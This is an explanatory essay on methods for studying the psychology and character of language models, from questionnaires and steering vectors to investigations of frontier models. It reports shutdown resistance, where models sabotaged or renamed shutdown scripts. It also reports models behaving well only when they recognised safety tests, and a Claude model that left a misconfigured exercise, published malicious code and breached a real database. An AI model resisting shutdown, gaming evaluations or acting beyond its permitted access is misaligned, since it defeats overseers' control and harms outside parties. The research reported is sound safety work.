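The quickest way to study a model's character is to ask the model about it, and many researchers have given models questionnaires designed for people and compared the average scores. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) checked whether the questions measure the same thing in models as in people. They gave two questionnaires to 401 people and 401 times to each of three GPT models, then kept the 365 people who passed checks for attention and speed. One questionnaire measured six ordinary personality traits with ten questions each, and the other measured dark traits such as sadism.

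If a questionnaire measures a trait, the answers to questions about that trait should rise and fall together. For example, people who say they make the first move in social situations also tend to say they make friends in new places. Factor analysis finds such groups of questions. The groups roughly matched the intended traits in the human answers, but most were arbitrary in the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first group in the models' answers consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored questions, where agreement counts against a trait, as "People think of me as someone who has a quick temper" counts against agreeableness. Some runs may have leaned towards agreeing with everything, which would move all the reversed scores together regardless of topic.

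GPT-3.5's score for sadistic cruelty probably doesn't measure sadism. Its average was higher than people's, but across its runs, higher sadism scores went with higher scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40), whereas in people they went with lower ones (−0.33). The third model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gave identical answers to some questions in every run, so the researchers could not do the same analysis on its answers.

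The study treats repeated runs of one model as if they were different people. If a model is more like one person answering 401 times, the variation between runs may be mostly noise, and factor analysis will find no traits even if the model has them. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested only GPT models, all now old.

Han and colleagues tested whether a model's description of itself predicts what it does. They gave 12 models questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology, running each combination of three standard prompts and three temperatures three times. In a card game, the models could take risks for a reward. In another task, they answered a moral dilemma and were then given it again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether they would give in. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well the models judged their own knowledge.

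Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction expected from research on people, which is no better than chance. Agreement seemed higher in larger models, at 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for the largest Qwen model, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

The figures for individual models depend on whether runs with a slightly higher score for, say, agreeableness also show more agreeable behaviour. This comparison may reveal little, because an assistant's scores hardly vary between runs. A model could be agreeable and give in to users in every run, and the analysis would still find no link.

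A second experiment avoids the problem because the researchers changed the scores on purpose. They told the models to be agreeable, then checked whether they could tell from questionnaires and behaviour which runs had received this instruction. In one version, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that a run had received the instruction by e^3.95, or about 52, other things being equal. The coefficient for giving in to the user was 0.03, a factor of only 1.03. Across three wordings of the instruction, the highest coefficient for behaviour was 0.32, a factor of about 1.4.

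This result is some evidence against a simple version of the role-play account, under which an agreeable character should act agreeably as well as describe itself that way. Perhaps a few adjectives in a prompt produce only a shallow performance, and training changes a character more thoroughly. Han and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which might work out what their character would do before acting.

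These studies suggest that researchers should validate a questionnaire on models before interpreting its scores, and should check those scores against behaviour. *Machine Psychology* still finds some use for self-reports as descriptions of how a model answers with a particular prompt. On this view, self-reports depend on both the model and the prompt, so a different prompt may produce a different personality.

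### Wording, remembered tests and the Clever Hans error

Behavioural tasks can also mislead because their results can depend on wording and other details. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on counting one of two words in a list. With 20 words in the list, its accuracy ranged from 29.6 to 76.2 percent across four versions of the task, which differed in details such as how often each word appeared. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so chance can't explain the gap. A researcher who ran only one version and treated it as representative would have been wrong about the other three, and more trials of the same version wouldn't have corrected the error.

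Researchers should vary the prompts as well as repeat them. Models can favour whatever comes last in a prompt, or answers common in their training data, so it also helps to shuffle the order of the options and score the answers in more than one way. A few extra words, such as "Let's think step by step", can change how well a model does, so a fair test of ability should include prompts that help.

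Another danger is that a model's training data already contained the test. Classic psychology experiments appear in many books and web pages, often with the answers. According to *Machine Psychology*, several studies found that older models made human-like errors of judgment that newer ones mostly did not. The newer models may reason better, or they may have learned the answers. Researchers usually address this by keeping the structure of a test but changing the names, wording and order of events, or by having a program generate new items each time. Peereboom's group instead used a questionnaire on dark traits that came out in December 2021, after the training data for two of their three models ended.

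The last problem is named after Clever Hans, a horse famous for doing arithmetic by tapping his hoof. His owner believed in his abilities, but an investigation found that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and posture, and that he did badly when they didn't know the answer. A language model takes its cues from the questioner's words instead, and its developers have trained it to please. Janus, the shared pen name of two people who spend much of their time exploring models, told Asterisk that a person's beliefs about a model influence everything they write to it and will "infect the model". Someone who treats a model as conscious may get answers that make it seem conscious.

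Even neutral instructions can influence a model's answers. In the cipher experiments by McCoy's group, the correct text of one message was "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time." GPT-4's version began "This decryption was engineered", apparently because the prompt had mentioned ciphers and decoding. Hou and colleagues told their models that they were subjects in a psychometric experiment and should try to be accurate. This may have encouraged the models to take care, but it makes it harder to know how they would respond to an ordinary user. A model may also recognise a test without being told.

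To do the equivalent of hiding the questioner's face, researchers can have someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the prompts, or have a program generate them. They can also write one set of prompts that hints at the expected answer and another that hints at the opposite. If the model's answers follow the hints, the experiment has measured the model's responsiveness to the questioner, whatever trait it was meant to measure.

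## Experiments on activity patterns across many neurons

Behavioural experiments usually leave several explanations open. To narrow them down, researchers can look for a psychological concept, such as honesty, inside the network. This method applies the Hopfieldian view and combines the top-down and bottom-up approaches, since the concept comes from psychology and the evidence from activations.

### From contrasting prompts to a direction

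Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named this approach and set out a procedure for it. For honesty, it goes as follows.

1. Write contrasting prompts. Zou's group took true statements and put each one after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The statement stays the same, so any difference should come from the instruction.
2. Record activations. The model processes both versions, and the researchers save the residual stream at the tokens of the statement.
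3. Find a direction. The simplest way is to subtract the average activations of the dishonest version from those of the honest one. Zou's group mostly used principal component analysis, which takes the differences between paired activations and finds the line along which they vary most. It doesn't show which end of the line is the honest one, so researchers need a few labelled examples to settle that.
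4. Read new text by projecting its activations onto the direction.
5. Steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for honest text and (1, 2) for dishonest text. The difference, (2, −1), gives the honesty direction and has length √5. If a new text produces the state (2, 2), the dot product of that state with the difference is 4 − 2 = 2, and its projection is 2/√5, or about 0.89. The honest average projects to about 2.24 and the dishonest one to 0, so the new text is slightly nearer the dishonest end. A researcher could steer the state towards honesty by adding half the difference, (1, −0.5). The state becomes (3, 1.5), and its projection rises to about 2.01.

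Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to find a direction. The honesty direction distinguished new cases of instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty more than 90 percent of the time. But a direction that detects a concept well may have no effect when researchers use it to steer the model. In an experiment on how good or bad a situation is for someone, a standard probe predicted the answer best, but steering with it barely changed the model's behaviour. The difference of means worked well for both prediction and steering, and removing it damaged the model's judgments. Zou's group recommend testing a direction by prediction, steering and removal, and also by putting it back to see whether performance recovers.

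They also tried the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models gave the right answer the highest probability only 32.3 percent of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest reading on a truthfulness direction raised the average to 60.7 percent. The researchers concluded that the models often knew the truth and failed to say it, which they called dishonesty. That seems too strong, because a misconception can be the most probable answer by being common in text. Asking the models to rate how true each answer was gave 47.2 percent without using activations, so part of the gap came from how the answers were scored.

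Steering with a fixed direction raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9 to 42.4 percent. The best result, 54.0 percent, still relied on prompting, because the researchers computed a new direction for each question by running the model once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to character traits. Their persona vectors turn an ordinary description of a trait into a direction. A model answers a set of questions with an instruction to show the trait, then with an instruction to avoid it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the vector at a given layer as

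v = (mean of h(x) over answers that show the trait) − (mean of h(x) over answers that don't)

where h(x) is the average residual stream over the tokens of answer x. Chen's group worked on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they showed that the vectors predict and control the changes in personality that narrow fine-tuning produces.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) later ran Chen's method unchanged on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The unsteered models scored between 4 and 34 percent for sycophancy and hallucination. Subtracting the vectors brought every score below 6 percent. The text mostly stayed coherent, except that the strongest steering against hallucination cut Llama's coherence score to 40 percent.

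Zeng's group tested steering for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. The group called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it, "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10, and "intractable" if it started low and stayed low. In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss, only 18 were steerable. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

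Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly brings out traits that a model's training discouraged, such as hyperbole and sycophancy. But a trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, and they only added vectors. Subtracting them would have better tested whether a direction controls a trait the model naturally shows.

"Intractable" can also mean that the method failed. Gpt-oss refused to write examples of evil answers, so there was nothing to average. The researchers then took an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original, which brought out the trait, though some refusals remained in the chain of thought. An auditor who stopped after the first attempt might have concluded that the model had no "evil" direction.

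### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors describe one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where the assistant lies among all the characters a model can play, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from a Claude model, they listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. They had each model answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role, discarded out-of-character answers, and averaged the activations from the rest.

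Between 4 and 19 principal components accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The first component was very similar in all three models, with fanciful characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, evaluators and consultants at the other, and the default assistant near the evaluators' end. Lu and colleagues chose the roles but not which difference between them would be largest, so this component depends less on their expectations than a direction for a trait named beforehand would. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activations minus the average of the role vectors.

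The researchers also followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one of these, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality." The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because the model's position depends so much on what the user has just said.

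To keep a model near the assistant end, the team used activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the residual stream, v is the axis as a vector of length 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the reading to 5. If the reading is already 7, nothing changes. The team tested capping in Qwen and Llama against jailbreaks that tell a model to play a harmful character. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65 to 88 percent of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. A cut of that size would reduce a jailbreak's success rate from 80 percent to about 32 percent. The team picked the best of many settings on these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller for new jailbreaks.

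Distance from the assistant is only a rough guide to harm. Its correlation with the rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but a model answered more harmful requests when playing a demon than when playing an angel.

Two later studies limit what the axis can explain. *ContextEcho* (2026) examines 23 leading models in long coding sessions and finds substantial drift in some of them, although coding had kept Lu's models stable. The two results may be compatible, because *ContextEcho* used much longer sessions and measured behaviour, mainly the models' tone and how they described themselves. But length can't be the whole reason, since some models drifted almost at once. In *Social Priors* (2026), versions of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned to have different social outlooks had all moved away from the assistant end, the antisocial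 one furthest. Capping the axis didn't affect how strongly they endorsed the outlook they had learned, so the shift along the axis doesn't seem to have caused the change in behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

The best case for combining psychology with a search inside the model began with an unexpected behavioural result. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the effect apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote it.

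Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They tested each model on 44 prompts. When a user needed money fast, a GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than training on absurd advice.

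The effect also appeared when the team trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the team suspected that the model already had a representation of a bad character to draw on. The model's chain of thought supported this suspicion, since it sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy persona".

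To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on the test prompts before and after the harmful training and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while at least 90 percent of its answers stayed coherent. Subtracting the same features from the misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers interpreted the features only after these tests, by reading the texts that activated them most. The strongest was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others related to sarcasm.

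The behavioural work supplied this search with the prompts on which the features became active and the score that reduced 1,000 candidates to ten. The idea of a persona contributed less directly, because the procedure wasn't designed to find one. That makes the result more convincing, since the researchers could have found features for insecure code or factual error instead. When they repeated the first step using only the harmful training data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so an auditor who didn't know what misbehaviour to expect might have noticed them.

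The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent.

Autoencoders had done badly against simpler methods in earlier tests, but Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with one than with simpler representation engineering. They also acknowledge that this audit was easy because they already knew the behaviour, it was common, and they could compare the model with a version from just before the harmful training.

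Later work mostly supports them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds a useful control. It extracts the persona directions before the model is made misaligned, then compares them with random directions. This is better evidence of a cause than a pattern found only in models that are already misaligned.

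*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers an alternative to the persona explanation, suggesting that harmful training may damage a model's ability to keep its characters apart instead of just selecting a worse one. To distinguish the two explanations, the paper proposes training a model on harmful examples while forcing it to keep giving the same questionnaire answers when it plays other characters. If the assistant still became malicious, selecting a bad character would be enough to explain it.

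The easy cure may also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that explains the unwanted behaviour, so that the model doesn't adopt it generally. In one experiment, the training data made models identify as Hitler 31 percent of the time. With inoculation, this stopped in nine of ten training runs when the prompt contained no special instruction. When the researchers included the training instruction again, the rate was close to 100 percent. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Wang's re-aligned models could conceivably have a similar problem.

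### Directions that track something else

Researchers choose most of these concepts in advance and name each direction after its concept, but the direction may not match its name. Zou's group found that their reading for immorality rose at the words "use the gun" even in harmless text, and they warned that it might not track intent.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested Zou's honesty direction and seven other existing lie detectors. They had three models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance.

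In the easiest test, true answers followed the assistant's prompt and false ones the character's, so a detector could succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test put both answers after the character's prompt. A third set the truth against obedience. The model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the detector compared "(13)", which is right but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]". These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

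| What the detector learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful (Zou and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same kinds of statements, plus cases where the instruction demanded a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

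Zou's detector scored the false but obedient answer higher 93 percent of the time, probably because of the contrasting prompts. A true statement follows the instruction after "be honest" but breaks it after "be untruthful", so the direction could have represented obedience.

The last detector in the table is von Klinski's own. Its training examples set truth against obedience, as the third test does, so its perfect score there is unsurprising, but it also did best with the characters. Other confusions probably remain unidentified. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" detector scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

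Researchers disagree about how a lie detector should treat a model that is playing a character. Von Klinski and colleagues say that a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, because the ordinary assistant believes otherwise. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, counts false statements by characters such as a medieval peasant as honest, because no one means to deceive. It also counts sarcasm and the translation of someone else's lie as honest, and reports that detectors often raise false alarms on such texts. No detector could satisfy both definitions, so researchers first have to settle what counts as a lie.

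Broader training data helps with the confusions, but not with the definition. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly when a model lied to please the user. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them.

### How reliably steering works

Steering can work on average and still fail in many individual cases. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. It measured how steering changed the score of the answer that showed the behaviour relative to the other answer. The average effect was positive, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending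 on the behaviour.

Steering worked best when the individual examples gave similar directions. The direction (2, −1) from the earlier example could come from pairs of texts that all differ by roughly (2, −1), or from a set in which half the pairs differ by (3, 1) and half by (1, −3). The two differences in the second set are at right angles, so their average describes neither very well. Researchers can check how similar the differences are before steering.

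Braun and colleagues used only Llama 2 7B, which is now old, and only multiple-choice questions. But other steering methods have the same problem. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried three of them on up to 36 models and found that many models didn't improve and some got worse. Models can also resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic. In 3.8 percent of cases, the model interrupted itself with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering continued.

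As with patching, success doesn't identify the direction that the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. If J describes how a small change in the activations changes the output, and u is a direction with no effect, so that Ju = 0, then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u steers exactly as v does. Suppose the residual stream had a third number that the later layers ignored. Then (2, −1, 0) and (2, −1, 5) would have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is only 0.41. Behaviour alone could never show which was the "real" honesty direction.

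Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. For example, they found that two vectors for positive sentiment in Llama pointed in fairly opposite directions (a similarity of −0.54) but led to similar text. Two vectors that barely affect the output would also lead to similar text, so this comparison means little without a measure of how much each one changed the output.

### Side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour affects others. They drew up a list of 67 behaviours and tested two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 15 and 20 of the behaviours didn't respond reliably to their own steering vectors. The researchers steered each model towards the remaining behaviours one at a time and had a judge model score the answers for all 67.

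Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs tested showed a side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. The experiment on pushing single neurons lacked this control.

A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. Other effects were harder to guess. Steering the smaller Gemma towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity of two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict opposite effects like these, and in practice it explained at most 23 percent of the variation. A steering direction can look unrelated to refusal and still change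 how often the model refuses. Ong's group did better by estimating how steering would propagate through the later layers. For the larger side effects, these estimates were right 68 to 78 percent of the time about whether a behaviour would increase or decrease.

Tang and colleagues found side effects in preventative steering, which Chen's group had proposed to protect a model during fine-tuning. Developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the weights, and then remove the vector. Chen's group had recommended the method because it preserved the model's general knowledge, and Tang's group confirmed that it did. But when Tang's group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data that encourages hallucination, the strongest preventative steering cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, while the score for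 hallucination, the trait it targeted, was still 77.3 percent.

That side effect was welcome, and it may largely have repaired damage from the training data, which seemed to have weakened refusals. With the sycophancy vector in Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while results on a second safety test improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so changes this small could be chance. The large changes are a reason for caution when steering a model so that it doesn't recognise a safety test, because the same steering might also change how often it refuses.

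## Investigations of unexpected behaviour in frontier models

Most of the experiments so far examined behaviour that researchers had chosen in advance. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, also have to explain behaviour that no one planned, and they can't pick a case that suits their methods. They often start with the model's own written reasoning because it is the easiest evidence to obtain.

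### Gemini and the shutdown script

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models had sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. The models were partway through a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs, which looked like self-preservation.

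In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause in a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model runs a command to request each problem until it receives the message "Done", and must then submit all its answers. Its third request returns a problem and a warning that the next request will shut it down. If it makes that request, it can't submit any answers.

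The team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem. By this standard, Gemini complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. In the rest, it mostly tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the scripts. A model that saved its results first and then complied would also have failed this test, so the 7 percent figure exaggerates Gemini's resistance.

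In a second version, the user's first message warned the model that a shutdown might come and said it must comply. Compliance rose to 84 percent. Some of the remaining runs were more troubling, because Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script or remove permission to run it.

The team then read what Gemini had written just after the shutdown notice. Whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. This suggested that Gemini resisted because it was unclear which of the user's two orders took priority. If so, stating the priority should end the resistance. The team rewrote the message to put shutdown above every other instruction, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs.

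| Version of the task | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

The clarified message also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped without running any command, apparently because it treated this as the way to accept the shutdown. Some of the earlier "resistance" was therefore an attempt to obey, and the rise from 84 to 100 percent doesn't measure the effect of the priority alone. With the same messages, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

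These results rule out a drive to survive strong enough to override clear instructions in this environment. They are weaker evidence about what Gemini would do under a real threat. In the version with an advance warning, it considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 89 percent of the non-compliant runs. A similar suspicion may explain why it stayed calm in the fourth version, since it would have had little reason to treat the threat of deletion as real.

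A commenter on the study made a different objection, that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal (an idea known as instrumental convergence), so a model may resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. On this view, Gemini did reason this way but gave more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied that the results require only a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a particular shutdown would prevent a particular task. The commenter answered that the narrow form was the worrying one, because a more capable model will notice that it applies to many other tasks.

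The two explanations are compatible. Conflicting orders explain Gemini's uncertainty about whether to obey, and instrumental reasoning explains why that uncertainty led it to tamper with a script. Both also predict that Gemini will comply once the prompt makes clear which instruction takes priority, so testing it with a clarified prompt can't distinguish between them. Using a model that had acquired its goal through fine-tuning would be a better test, because there would be no instruction to clarify.

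Clear instructions don't stop every model from resisting shutdown. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which still resisted. One of Palisade's prompts told models that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter prompting mostly reduced resistance, but that resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent in xAI's Grok 4. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings in its own set-up and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's. The team took this as further evidence that small changes in wording have large effects. That seems right for Gemini, but it is hard to see how ambiguity could explain Grok 4's resistance.

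### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Gemini's reasoning contained a good clue because it described the conflict the model faced. In September 2025 Anthropic had a harder problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour was suspiciously good. Anthropic used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that give a model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of them, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none. But in more than 80 percent, Sonnet 4.5's output included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

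Behaviour alone couldn't show what this zero meant. When a model recognises a scenario as a test, it might refuse to delete evidence because deleting it is wrong or because someone may be testing it, and its answer would be the same either way. Anthropic could have discarded the runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test, but that would help only if the model always mentioned its suspicions.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied Anthropic's model, describes how the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model from partway through its later training and compared that version with the finished one. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those whose activity on the test scenarios had increased most. For the honeypots, the researchers measured the features before the model replied, so its own remarks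 about testing couldn't have caused the increase. These honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, which may have made them unusually easy to recognise.

A second method exaggerated the difference between two models. It computes each token's score as

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If Sonnet 4 gives a token a score of 1, Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3 and α is 1, the amplified score is 5. With this change, the model pointed out tests more often and earlier. In one scenario, it pointed out the test when the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that some recognition was present but too weak to appear in the text.

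To find out whether recognising tests affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from it using ten autoencoder features and four directions from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting any of these 14 directions made the model mention tests less. With most of them, it misbehaved in 0 to 5 percent of the honeypots, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour.

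Google DeepMind later summarised the case as a rise from 0 to roughly 8 percent, and concluded that the tests had measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment. The figure is accurate, but it comes from the most effective of 14 directions. Eight failures in 100 scenarios are also compatible with an underlying rate of about 4 to 15 percent. The 8 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when nobody is testing it.

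The conclusion also goes further than Anthropic's results support. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned a test and never misbehaved. Steering the model to suppress this recognition raised misbehaviour to a few percent, compared with more than 40 percent for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero even with steering. If Sonnet 4.5 had improved only because it recognised tests, suppressing that recognition should have returned misbehaviour to roughly the old rates, unless the steering left much of the recognition in place. Anthropic itself concluded that recognition explained part of the improvement.

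A coarse direction was enough because Anthropic only had to weaken the model's recognition and see whether its behaviour changed. Similarly, people can find out whether daylight is keeping them awake by closing the curtains, without knowing anything about the cells of the eye. For this kind of test, a direction has to overlap with recognition and have little effect on anything else that matters to the behaviour. It doesn't have to be the direction that the model itself uses, and nobody has to know which neurons carry it.

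It is harder to be sure that the direction affects little else. The contrasting prompts never mentioned good or bad conduct, and the random features make general damage an unlikely explanation. But in one example the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should, which is unusual for models that misbehave without steering. The researchers thought the steering might have made it act without considering ethics, or simply damaged its reasoning. Either effect would be different from making the model take the situation to be real. A more detailed account of the mechanism would have helped by showing what else the subtraction had changed.

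Anthropic's researchers found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive anyone. When steered, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue aims of its own. They suspect that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even so, the tests could underestimate what the model would do in real use. Anthropic declined to publish full results on three similar families of scenarios for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because it didn't trust them to represent real behaviour, according to a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison.

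Better tests would reduce the need for the steering. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a system that runs models on realistic tasks. The models couldn't reliably distinguish its versions of real deployment tasks from the originals, but they could still partly identify as tests the safety scenarios, which matter most here.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it thought a situation was artificial. In 2026 other Claude models attacked real computer systems while describing them as part of an exercise. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In each, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice system and retrieving a secret. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

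The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It read that a fictional employee in the exercise regularly installed a software package, and that no package of that name existed yet on PyPI, Python's public package library. The model found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published malicious code under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them scanners run by security companies. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real company's database. Throughout the incident, the model kept writing that the internet it was using was a simulation.

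In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. By then, it had several other kinds of evidence about Mythos 5.

| Source of evidence | What the researchers did | What they found |
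|---|---|---|
| The original transcript | Checked how the model described each result it received | It called 72% simulated and 1% real, and didn't address the question for the rest |
| Other copies of the model | Showed them the same results one at a time | They judged 79% to come from real systems |
| Follow-up questions | Paused the run and asked whether its actions might affect real systems | Up to 88% of answers admitted this soon after it chose its plan, but almost none did when it published the package |
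| Edited replays | Added signs that the internet was real just before it committed to the plan | It acknowledged more often that the target might be real (88% instead of 11%), but acted outside the exercise about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Internals | Read the activations at 234 steps where it called the environment simulated | 19% contained a signal that it was real |

The first two rows are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the comparison isn't quite fair. The copies answered a direct question, whereas the original model only had an opportunity to comment. The copies also didn't see the instruction that there was no internet access, which would have led even a careful reasoner who trusted it to discount some signs of a real network.

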